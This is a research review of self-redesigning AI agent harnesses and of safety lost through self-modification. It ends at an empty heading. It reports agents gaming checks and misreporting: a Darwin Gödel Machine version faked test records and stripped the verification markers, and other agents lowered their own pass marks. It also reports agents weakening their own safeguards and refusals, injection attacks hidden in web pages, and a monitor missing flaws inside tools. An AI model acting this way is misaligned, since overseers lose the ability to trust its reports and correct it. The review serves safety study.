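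Redesign raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, gains of about 80 per cent. Revising only the memory gave average scores of 59.3 and 25.9, so the new instructions and tools contributed a large part of the gain. Some of these tools compared successive images of the game or marked routes through it. With Opus 4.8, redesign raised the score in 19 of the 25 games and lowered it in four.

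The researchers also tested redesign on five games and simulators from the EdgeBench benchmark, with 12 hours for each. The starting designs were Claude Code and Codex, the commercial harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Redesign raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, an overall gain of about 11 per cent.

In both benchmarks, the agent that redesigned its harness did better than one that kept the original, professionally designed harness and used the same budget to improve its play. But redesign had two advantages that many deployed systems lack. The games gave the agent frequent, detailed feedback, and only its best result counted. A bad redesign wasted time but could not lower a score the agent had already reached, a protection that a system serving customers all day does not have.

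The human designs were also fixed in advance, while the agent could adapt to each game. An engineer who watched the same game and rewrote the tools between attempts might have done equally well, but nobody tested this.

### Sixteen redesigned agents

A rising average score does not show whether an agent can still do everything it did before, so Xiaobo Wang and colleagues looked at individual tasks. They applied four redesign methods (AHE, A-Evolve, HyperAgents and GEPA) to two harnesses on two benchmarks, which produced sixteen redesigned agents, all using GPT-5.4. One benchmark has 97 tasks in which the agent deals with a bank's customers, and the other, Terminal-Bench 2, has 89 tasks.

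The agents could edit the source code of one harness, MiniSWE, but in the other, Codex, they could change only the outer layers, such as prompts and skills. Each redesign ran for 20 generations. The researchers then ran the seed and the selected final version eight times on every task. They measured reliability (the share of all attempts that succeeded) and coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts).

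Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen agents and coverage in ten, but every agent lost between two and ten tasks that its seed had solved at least once. At the top of that range, HyperAgents raised MiniSWE's reliability on the banking tasks from 27.4 to 32.6 per cent. The new version solved 13 tasks that the seed had never solved, but failed on 10 that the seed had solved.

Not all of these losses are real regressions. An agent that solves a task one time in eight on average will fail all eight attempts about 34 per cent of the time, even if nothing has changed. Two sets of runs with the same seed would therefore show some gains and losses, and the study does not report how many.

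The records of individual runs show that some changes in behaviour were real. In one banking task, successes fell from five out of eight attempts to none. In the failed run the researchers examined, the new version opened one account and stopped, although the customer had also asked it to open a savings account and put money into it. In a database repair task, successes rose from none to seven, apparently because the new version copied a log file before inspecting it, whereas the seed had destroyed the log.

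Human-built designs also differ in which problems they solve. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading human-built harnesses, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software problems. Together they solved 184, but the best solved only 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. Switching from one of these harnesses to another would also have lost some abilities and gained others. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports that agents lost earlier abilities, by up to 34.7 per cent, when somebody else changed their harness. Any change to a harness therefore risks regressions, whoever makes it. Self-redesign adds more changes, up to 20 in a row here, with no person checking each one.

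Better reliability often cost more, too. Eight of the eleven agents that became more reliable also became more expensive per attempt.

On new tasks, the results were better than those of Yike Wang and colleagues. Ten of the sixteen agents, including seven of the eight that used AHE or HyperAgents, became more reliable on tasks that the redesign had not used. On the 20 such tasks from Terminal-Bench, AHE improved MiniSWE's success rate by about 8 percentage points and Codex's by 2 to 3. The earlier study had found no change for GPT-5.4 with the same redesign method on a slightly different version of the benchmark. The longer redesign, with 20 generations instead of five rounds, could explain the difference, but so could chance, since both groups of test tasks were small.

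A harness's improvement on one kind of work is also a poor guide to how it will perform on another. On a second set of customer-service tasks, coverage fell for seven of eight agents. On a second coding benchmark, coverage rose for seven of eight, although all four MiniSWE agents became slightly less reliable.

### Choosing, combining and rejecting changes

Xiaobo Wang and colleagues also examined individual steps of the loop to find out how useful changes arise and get lost.

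When an agent decides which version to improve next, the version with the highest score may not be the best choice. The researchers took four finished agents for each combination of benchmark and harness, produced three new versions from each by the same procedure, and measured the average improvement. The agent with the highest test score did not lead to the largest improvement in any of the four groups. The methods' own selection rules picked the best starting point 17.5 and 8.8 per cent of the time on the banking tasks, below the 25 per cent expected from random choice, and 59.5 and 55.7 per cent of the time on the coding tasks.

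This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an agent may have scored high partly by luck, which would make its successors seem to improve less. With only four groups, the experiment shows that the current score can mislead, but not that agents should ignore it.

Changes also affect one another. The researchers took eight redesigned agents, split each agent's changes into two parts, and applied each part separately to the seed. The table shows reliability for two of these agents, both from HyperAgents.

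| Agent | Seed | First part only | Second part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Coding, Codex | 69.9 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 72.6 |

In the banking case, the first part of the redesign replaced typed commands with structured tools, and the second added step-by-step instructions. The tools alone gained 7.0 points and the instructions alone gained 4.6, but together they gained only 5.2, so the final agent was worse than one with only the new tools would have been. In the coding case, each part seemed harmful alone, but the two together helped. A gate that tested changes one at a time would have accepted both parts in the banking case and rejected both in the coding case, and both decisions would have been wrong. In six of the eight agents, the full redesign was more reliable than either part alone.

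The experiment on gates compared the methods' original rules, most of which accept any valid version, with a stricter gate. The strict gate accepted a version only if it had a higher average than the last accepted version and an average loss of no more than 0.05 across tasks. Each of the sixteen groups contained the seed and three later versions. The original rules kept the best version in fifteen groups, and the strict gate kept it in six.

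In three of those six, the best version was the seed, which the gate keeps automatically. A redesigned version was best in thirteen groups, and the strict gate kept it in only three of them. The gate judged each version on two runs of about 20 tasks, so random failures could easily look like regressions. Like the Two-Gate rule, the strict gate can therefore reject real improvements. The loose rules keep nearly everything, so someone else has to work out which version is good.

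### A revised redesign method

From these findings, the researchers developed EvoAudit, a procedure in which agents study the records of past redesign runs and propose changes to the redesign method itself. They applied four such changes to A-Evolve and called the result Audit-Guided Evolution:

- **Selection.** If several versions tie for the highest score, the method picks one that has lost the fewest of the seed's abilities.
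- **Diagnosis.** Reports have to separate what the agent did from guesses about why.
- **Editing.** Before changing anything, the redesigning agent states what it observed, the suspected cause, when the new behaviour should apply and what it might harm.
- **Gate.** A version must score higher than the one it came from, or score the same at a lower cost.

The table compares reliability in the four settings. The last column counts tasks by coverage, as before.

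| Setting | Seed | Original A-Evolve | Best of the four older methods | Revised method | Tasks gained and lost by revised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 26.3 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 13 and 2 |
| Banking, Codex | 30.3 | 28.1 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 15 and 5 |
| Coding, MiniSWE | 65.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 5 and 2 |
| Coding, Codex | 69.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 3 and 1 |

The revised method improved on its seed in all four settings, whereas the original A-Evolve did worse than the seed in three. It beat the best older method by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, which could be chance because each method ran once per setting. Xiaobo Wang and colleagues derived the four changes from earlier runs on the same two benchmarks, so the method still needs testing on tasks that were not used to design it. The revised method, too, lost between one and five tasks per setting.

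Codex is a commercial product, so its results provide some evidence about professional human design. The revised method improved Codex by 7.9 points on the banking tasks but by only 3.5 on coding, which OpenAI built it for. Agents may be better at adapting a human design to a new kind of work than at improving it on the work it was made for.

### Redesigned harnesses and the best human-built ones

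The experiments so far started from a human design. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents start from a very simple harness and compared the result with the work of human specialists. Nine language models each had up to 48 hours and 20 rounds to improve a harness for a separate, fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They practised on 160 tasks, and the researchers then tested the last version of each harness on 448 others.

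The human-built baseline combined three existing frameworks, one each for web search, office work and general tasks. The table shows the scores of the two best self-redesigning agents.

| Harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Redesigned by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Redesigned by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
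| Human-built frameworks | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best redesign came within 1.2 points of the human-built frameworks. About 13 of its 16.6 points of improvement came from the search tasks, where the seed had no web tools and GPT-5.6 Sol added some. Any engineer would probably have made that change first. Office work, which depends on specialised procedures, improved much less. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human-built framework by 3.1 points, but that is only two tasks out of 64, in a single run.

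The human side had an advantage because it could use a specialist framework for each of the three kinds of work, while the agents had to produce one harness for all three. However, the researchers chose the tasks by checking which ones responded to better harnesses, using harnesses from four language models. Three of those models later took the top three places, and the selection may have favoured tasks that suit the kinds of improvement these models make.

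Huang and colleagues also found that several models reached a good design early and then made it worse. More rounds still helped overall for the two models they tested with different budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, while two other models cost under $40 each and scored only 3 to 5 points lower.

In one run, Qwen3.7-Max redesigned the harness of a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7 because search improved, but the score for general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. An operator who saw only the overall score would have kept this redesign.

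The engineers who built the three frameworks did not have the 160 practice tasks, did not work under a 48-hour limit and were not designing for this particular model. Nobody knows how much better or worse they would have done under those conditions.

### Designs for groups of agents

Some automated methods design a whole group of language-model agents, including its roles and lines of communication. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six groups of agents with a single agent on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. All of them used GPT-4.1. People designed five of the groups, with fixed roles and rules for debate or delegation. The sixth, EvoAgent, evolves its agents' prompts automatically.

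EvoAgent solved 79.7 per cent of problems, the single agent 76.7 per cent and the human-designed groups between 67.9 and 74.9 per cent. EvoAgent led the single agent by about 3 points in each of the three runs, but used 27 per cent more tokens (the word fragments a model processes). About two thirds of its lead came from one benchmark, a set of general reasoning problems, and it did worse than the single agent on competition mathematics.

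The result also reversed on GAIA, whose longer tasks require searching the web and reading files. EvoAgent solved 36.4 per cent of them in a single run, compared with 37.6 per cent for the single agent and 46.7 per cent for Jarvis, a human-designed group of agents. EvoAgent also used nearly five times as many tokens as Jarvis. Fu and colleagues rebuilt all six designs in a common framework, which made the comparison fairer but meant that none ran exactly as its creators intended.

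Other systems change the group in response to how a task is going. *EvoMAS* (Xu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a component to pick agents from a fixed pool and rearrange them at each stage of a task. It succeeded on 65.0 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 34.8 per cent for the best earlier automated designs. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 9 to 14 tasks, so the true difference could be much smaller. *MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) trains one model to design a group and another to find its weaknesses. The second model reads the record of a run, changes a role, a link or a tool, and runs the group again on the same task. In training, its reward for each change is how much the score rises or falls.

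Lin and colleagues report better overall results than earlier automated methods, but neither they nor Xu and colleagues list human-designed systems among those they compared. The EvoMAS team deliberately left such systems out because people often tailor them to a particular benchmark. Excluding them makes the comparison between automated methods cleaner, but readers can't tell from it whether those methods now outperform human designers.

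Automated search can also test the rules of thumb that human designers use. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept all 28,568 usable designs that a search program produced for 26 kinds of logic puzzle, instead of only the winners. They looked for features that went with higher scores, then checked these on searches they had set aside. On a scale from 0 to 1, designs in which agents took turns adding to a shared document scored 0.135 higher than designs in which they debated. More specific prompts went with an increase of 0.118. Designs that began with agents working separately, followed by a single merge of their answers, scored slightly lower than others. A person could use these findings to choose a better starting design, but the findings may not hold for tasks other than puzzles.

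### Agents and expert reviewers

A redesign decision also requires judging whether a proposed design is sound. *SLR-Eval* (2026) compares agents' judgement with that of human experts, using 58 real proposals for changes to seven large software projects, including Linux and Python. Each project's experienced developers discuss a proposal in public, find faults and agree on revisions before the change goes ahead. An agent receives the original proposal, the code and earlier proposals, but not the discussion, and must find the faults and suggest revisions itself.

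One proposal was meant to make Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, start groups of related programs together. The proposed rule placed one program at a time and held its processor until the rest of the group had places. If two groups each needed four processors and only four were free, each could hold two and wait for two more, so neither could start. The human reviewers noticed this problem before anyone implemented the proposal.

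The researchers turned the experts' conclusions into 1,726 criteria, weighted by importance. A score of 1 means full agreement with the experts, and an agent loses points for contradicting them. The best of the 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, scored 0.447, and 35.6 per cent of the criteria were not met by any agent. The agents were better at noticing contradictions in a proposal than omissions. They did worst on a proposal's scope and main design decisions, where on average they met 11.1 per cent of the criteria for identifying faults. When they did find a fault, their revisions met only 47 per cent of the matching criteria.

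These models are recent, and newer than those in most of the redesign experiments above, so outdated technology is unlikely to explain the weakness. The weakness matters for self-redesign because an agent that overlooks what is missing from a design will also fail to test for it.

However, the benchmark probably understates the agents' ability, because they get no credit for good points that the experts did not raise. They are also compared with the combined judgement of about 15 reviewers per proposal, who wrote 94 comments on average and could respond to one another. No reviewer took the test alone, and one who did might also score well below 1. The agents had no time limit, but they worked offline and could not ask the proposal's author questions.

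### The missing test against a human designer

None of these studies compares an agent's design, on new tasks, with one that a person made from the same seed, practice tasks and budget. Such a test looks affordable. The redesign runs of Xiaobo Wang and colleagues cost between about 720 and 2,370 dollars each, which would pay an engineer for 7 to 24 hours at 100 dollars an hour. Several engineers would have to take part, because a single one could be unusually good or bad. The researchers would also need to decide whether the engineers may use language models, as many now do at work.

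The same study made a small comparison between EvoAudit's choices and those of human experts. Eight experts looked at the problems behind the four changes in the revised method, and each chose a direction for solving them before seeing EvoAudit's proposals. On average, six of the eight chose the same direction as EvoAudit, and between six and seven were willing to test its proposal as written. The proposals therefore seemed sensible to most of the experts. But the experts picked from prepared options, and nobody built the alternatives preferred by those who disagreed, so the exercise cannot show whose designs would have worked better.

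Huang and colleagues cite one benchmark that compares agents with human experts, RE-Bench from 2024. It covers AI research and development more broadly, but its approach could be a model for testing redesign directly.

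## Experiments on safety lost through self-modification

A redesigned agent can solve more tasks than its seed agent and still be less safe. It may carry out harmful requests that it used to refuse, obey instructions that a stranger planted on a web page, or pass on private information. Experiments that measure only task success would miss this loss of safety, so some researchers have given agents the same safety tests before and after self-modification.

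Self-modification is likely to make an agent less safe when its score doesn't measure the harm that its safety rules prevent. Suppose an assistant has to ask its user before it sends a file. If every file in its practice tasks is harmless, asking only slows it down, so an assistant that redesigns itself to finish more tasks has a reason to drop the rule.

An agent can also become less safe in steps too small to notice. If each redesign made it 2 per cent less likely to refuse harmful requests, comparing two successive versions would probably not reveal the change, but after 20 redesigns the agent would refuse a third fewer of these requests. Such losses can build up even if the agent's goals never change, as in the ten-task example by Moser and colleagues.

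### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to four parts of an agent: its model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The table gives their results for three of these, in per cent. The figures for weights come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*. The harmful requests were for malicious software, and the last column gives the results after the researchers added a short safety reminder.

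| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

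The agent that changed its weights had trained itself to use a computer by focusing on its recent failures. Afterwards it followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing sites. Shao and colleagues also tested models that set themselves coding problems and learn from the solutions. Two such models became gradually less safe over 200 training steps. Safety can fall even when the training data a model makes for itself contain nothing harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

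The agent with a memory spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. Its model did not change, but when it had access to these notes, the agent refused only slightly more than half of the harmful requests.

In the workflow test, a search program looked for the design that solved the most ordinary programming problems. It selected a design that makes three independent attempts and then picks the best. The picking step tended to choose detailed answers, and more detailed malicious software can do more damage. Repetition alone may explain much of the fall in refusals from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3 per cent of the time, all three refuse only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³), which is close to the measured rate. A human designer might well have added repeated attempts too, since they are an easy way to raise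 scores.

The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. In one test, agents did a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task where a flaw in the tool could matter. Across 25 such cases, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. Shao and colleagues did not report how often the same models would have written equally unsafe code from scratch for the second task, so the figure may mostly reflect poor programming. In another test, agents decided whether to turn software from the internet into a tool. The researchers had planted malicious code in all 371 samples, and the most careful model refused only 7.3 per cent. A reminder to check for danger raised this to 69 per cent. Any agent that downloads software could make the same mistake, whether or not it redesigns itself.

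### Memories that reward the wrong behaviour

An agent may also learn a shortcut from its successes. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent remembered its past actions and customers' ratings of them. It behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Regular testing might not have caught this in time, because there was no earlier decline.

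In a more controlled version, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. Each of 40 cases contained past actions, their ratings and a new request. In one medical case, a patient with a gunshot wound asked for help, and the agent only reassured the patient and suggested deep breathing, responses that had earned good ratings in its memories. None of the models acted unsafely without the memories.

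In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with 11 newer models. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses, calculated from their results for each model.

| Area | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
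| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

Newer models therefore still had the problem, and a written warning helped much less in customer service than in sales. Memory was not the only cause in sales, because the starting figure there was already high. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe response in any of the cases, so the failure is not inevitable. However, each area had only ten cases per model, and the researchers chose memories that pointed towards the wrong action. The results show how easily bad lessons can mislead an agent, but they don't measure how often agents learn such lessons.

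Liu and colleagues also repeated the tool tests, and agents reused a tool unsafely in 24 to 56 per cent of cases. The report compares this with a rate of zero before self-improvement, but an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one, so the comparison proves little. Without a safety reminder, the models adopted between 82 and 95 per cent of the malicious software. The reminder cut this from 95 to 3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88 to 87 per cent for Kimi K2.

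### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Memories can weaken safety even if they contain no bad lesson. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful tasks. In all 21 comparisons, covering seven models and three safety tests, the agents with experience carried out more harmful tasks than those without it, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

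An agent with a memory also has more text to read, which might distract it. To test this, the researchers replaced the experience with uninformative text of the same length, added to the agent's instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | Before | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
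| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the experience therefore caused the loss of safety. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but never when to stop. GPT-4o became less safe when it read more of these notes at once, even though each note was harmless.

Agents sometimes avoided harm at first only because they failed to act. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the experience mainly helped the agent produce its answer in the right format. An agent that becomes more capable in this way is more dangerous, but it is no less willing to refuse than before.

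Storing examples of refusals made the agents safer again, but it also made them refuse harmless requests. The agents showed no sign of recovering by themselves, and their safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

### A personal assistant that writes its own rules

The experiments so far used plainly harmful requests or memories written by researchers. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary requests to a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first did tasks that rewarded speed or completeness, and it could change its operating rules, memory handling or tools. It then did tasks where habits suited to the first tasks might be harmful. In one case, the assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, instead of by default.

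Assistants that had changed themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a search program had looked for tasks on which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one did not. Across every version of the tasks that the search tried, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 per cent) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24 per cent). In 514 cases only the changed assistant failed, and in 242 only the unchanged one did.

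The second comparison is fairer, although the search still favoured tasks on which the modified assistants were likely to fail. Self-modification made failures about a third more common, but many would have happened without it. It also raised task completion on the 720 selected tests from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent.

Changes to tools led to failures more often than changes to rules or memory, and they were harder to notice. Das and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of danger. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs that followed changes to rules or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that followed changes to tools. An agent can reason sensibly about using a tool without mentioning the flaw inside it.

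### An edit that defeated its own check

In all these cases, the agents lost something that their scores did not measure. An agent can also tamper with the measure. The clearest example comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites a coding agent, tests each new version and keeps an archive of versions to build on. In the main experiment in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the system raised the agent's success rate on a set of software problems from 20 to 50 per cent, and the researchers found no harmful behaviour in the resulting agents.

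The agent sometimes pretended to use tools. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes how the agent wrote a false record of software tests it had never run. It later read this record and concluded that its code had passed. This is close to what Bölöni and Marinescu call "self-deceit".

The researchers then asked the system to solve the problem. They scored each version from 0 to 2 based on markers that showed whether the agent had really used its tools. In a run of 150 rounds, one version got a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. Without the markers, the check could not detect false records, so the version passed. Another version made real progress on the problem but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the version that cheated.

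The agent cheated even though the code that performed the check was hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the agent could see that code. They discovered the edit because the archive records every change. The record was enough to reveal one conspicuous edit in a short experiment with three tasks, but reviewers could more easily miss a subtle edit among thousands.

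Newer work suggests that misleading improvements are common. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of agents that repeatedly optimise code while seeing only some of the tests. In 73.8 per cent of the optimisations on one benchmark and 46.8 per cent on another, the visible score improved but performance on the hidden tests did not. Not all of these agents cheated, since honest changes can also suit the visible tests by chance, but in either case the visible score is misleading for anyone deciding whether to keep the change.

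Agents that write their own tests can go wrong more easily. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes how they can choose easier cases or lower the pass mark, so that their score rises without any improvement in real use. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a redesigned harness whose perfect security score was not evidence of real security, because it came from the same tasks that had guided the redesign. A harness can store details of those tasks in its code, or alter the files that grade it if it has access to them. The paper therefore bases its case on tasks that the redesigning agent never saw.

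### Forty-eight hours on Moltbook

Most of these experiments involve a single agent. Liu and colleagues also let agents change themselves in a large public community. They used OpenClaw, a free program that runs a language-model agent on its owner's computer and lets it handle files, browse the web and send messages. The agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where OpenClaw agents post, comment and vote.

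Each agent had a SOUL file containing its core instructions. The researchers wrote three versions. The first told the agent to trust others unconditionally, the second to cooperate but do limited checks, and the third to put security first and always verify. The agents ran on four language models and could decide what to change.

The agents stored what they learned in six kinds of places: their current context, new text files, logs, Python code, SOUL files and files that describe skills. Finding out what such an agent has learned therefore means checking far more than its memory.

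Some models rewrote their SOUL files more readily than others. MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active, while less capable models read the forum without changing their core instructions. Agents that started with the security-first file mostly left it unchanged. A cautious starting design may therefore be somewhat resistant to modification, though this evidence comes from one short experiment.

The researchers then tested whether self-modification had made agents easier to manipulate. They built 30 web pages with hidden instructions that tried to make an agent reveal secrets or take unauthorised actions. They gave all four models the SOUL file that one MiniMax agent had rewritten from the middle version. The table shows how many of the 30 attacks succeeded.

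| Model | Original SOUL file | Rewritten SOUL file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 10 |

Resistance improved for every model, contrary to what the other experiments might suggest. For two models the difference was a single case, which could easily be chance. More importantly, three models received a file written by the agent that was hardest to fool, so the test does not show how they would have done with their own edits or with those of an agent that began by trusting everyone. The test also left out changes to code, skills and other files.

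Liu and colleagues think the agents became more careful because so many Moltbook posts discuss security. An agent classified 34 of the 100 most popular posts as being about security and another 12 as being about attacks. This explanation is plausible, but nobody compared these agents with others that read a forum without such posts. If it is correct, the agents' caution depended on what they happened to read, and a different forum could have made them less careful.

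### How changes spread between agents

In the Moltbook experiment, people copied the rewritten file from one agent to the others. Such changes can also spread without people if agents share a memory or a library of skills, or if new agents start as copies of successful ones. The survey of security risks *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this inheritance of acquired traits "Lamarckian propagation".

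A bad change can spread because it usually works. Suppose an agent writes a skill that does harm in one of every 200 uses. An agent that tries it 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If 50 agents then adopt the skill and each uses it 20 times a day, it would do harm five times a day on average. Every agent had a good reason to copy the skill, so looking for an obviously bad decision would not reveal the cause.

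Undoing the change may also take several steps. If one agent still has the skill, the others can copy it again. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which deleting the records that had led to a harmful skill did not remove the skill.

There is less experimental evidence on changes spreading between agents than on changes within one agent. In the customer-service simulation, a single refund changed one agent's behaviour. Agents that shared a memory might all have learned the same lesson from that refund, but Shao and colleagues did not test this.

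### Failures that only self-modification makes possible

Many of the failures in these experiments also happen to agents that cannot modify themselves. Lin and colleagues distinguish ordinary attacks that self-modification makes permanent from attacks that have no equivalent in a fixed agent. In the table, this distinction covers accidents as well as attacks.

| Failure | Fixed agent | Self-modifying agent | Role of self-modification |
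|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys a planted instruction | A reset ends the problem | The instruction may stay in memory, tools or weights | Prolongs it |
| Agent writes insecure code | One task suffers | The code may become a tool for later tasks | Prolongs it |
| Agent cheats on a test | One result is wrong | Later versions may inherit the cheat | Prolongs it |
| Agent spoils the feedback it trains on | Does not arise | Each round of training can reinforce the error | Makes it possible |
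| Agent redesigns its own safeguards | Does not arise | A safeguard becomes one more part to optimise | Makes it possible |

Lin and colleagues regard the last of these as the most serious. They call it "optimizer-optimizee collapse" because the system that makes the changes also undergoes them. If the design that an agent may revise includes a permission check, the agent can weaken the check, even without ill intent or an outside attacker, for the same reason it would speed up a slow tool.

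The Darwin Gödel Machine's edit is a borderline case of safety lost through self-modification. Ordinary coding agents also tamper with tests, but here the tampering became part of the agent's design. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that this matters because later versions inherit the edit and can build further changes on it.

Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent designed from the start to modify itself, to show how long ordinary attacks can last. All 40 test attacks left a lasting change, and Hermes's own security scanner caught only one. In their broader survey, the researchers also conclude that no effective defence exists for 17 of the 25 combinations of component and stage they examine, though this is their judgement rather than a measurement.

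The survey also notes that people can reverse changes to text but cannot precisely undo changes to weights. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights also erases everything useful the agent has learned since. Text is easier to repair, but people must first find it, which takes some work when an agent like OpenClaw keeps what it learns in six kinds of places.

### Whether an agent stays correctable

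A lost safeguard does less harm if people can restore it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Two-Gate rule, argue that self-modification can also make later correction less effective. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- The agent simplifies its picture of the world and loses a concept, such as consent, that a correction depends on.
- It gives corrections less weight when it learns.
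- It changes the rule for accepting modifications, and then rejects those that would make it easier to correct.

If an agent learns from both task scores and human corrections, and the corrections tend to lower its score, it can raise the score by giving them less weight. It would still accept every correction and keep getting better at its tasks, but each correction would change its behavior less. The capacity theorem also implies that there may be too few corrections to guide an agent whose flexibility keeps growing.

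Most current agents can modify themselves only in limited ways. If an agent's weights are fixed, it cannot change how its model learns or which concepts the model has. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, kept its language model fixed throughout. People can also delete such an agent's notes, restore its original harness and test it from outside.

This reply is a better argument that people can undo the damage than that the damage won't happen. Zhao and colleagues' agents had fixed weights and still became less safe. Correcting such an agent often means giving it a written instruction, which other text can override. Das and colleagues found that rules the agents had written for themselves, with words such as "always", often overrode their original safety instructions.

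External evaluation also helps only if the agent cannot alter it or choose which edits persist. HyperAgents already gives agents some of that power, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the Gödel Agent system does too.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent may become harder to correct even if it keeps receiving updates, because it may store an update as a narrow exception. An assistant that learns not to give an employer its user's address, for instance, might still give out the phone number. Researchers could measure this by applying the same correction before and after the agent modifies itself and comparing how widely its behaviour changes. Apart from the group's small experiment on artificial data, the evidence for a loss of correctability is still mostly theoretical.

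### What laboratory tests leave unknown

None of these experiments measures how often self-modification causes harm in real use. The researchers chose requests, memories and web pages that were likely to expose a weakness. The harm from GPT-4o's increase from 37 to 51 per cent of harmful web tasks would depend on how often a service receives such requests. Deployed systems may have filters, limited permissions or human reviewers that the tests left out. But real attackers can study a particular agent and adapt their attacks to it, whereas the tests were fixed.

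Most of the studies changed one part of an agent at a time. Das and colleagues tested changes to rules, memory and tools separately, and Liu and colleagues tested only the SOUL file. A deployed agent may change all of these together over many months, and the effects might cancel out or reinforce one another.

Language models also did much of the judging. In the personal-assistant study, Kimi K2.5 was one of the three models tested and also judged every result. Zhao and colleagues report that their automatic judgements closely matched human ones, but a judge may still miss the same problems as the agents it assesses.

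It is also unclear how much of the safety loss comes from self-modification rather than from improving an agent by any means. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made models less safe by training them further on harmless data. A human engineer who gave an agent the same notes, or the same three attempts at each task, might have caused a similar decline. The engineer could have run a safety test before release, but an agent could also do this if its designers made safety part of its score.

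## Failures of self-managing systems in operation

Large internet companies run self-managing systems around the clock, whereas researchers in a laboratory can choose the tasks and stop a run that goes wrong. When one of these companies' systems fails badly, the company often publishes an account. Two such accounts, from Amazon and Google, are detailed enough to trace a wrong decision from cause to repair.

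### The Amazon outage of October 2025

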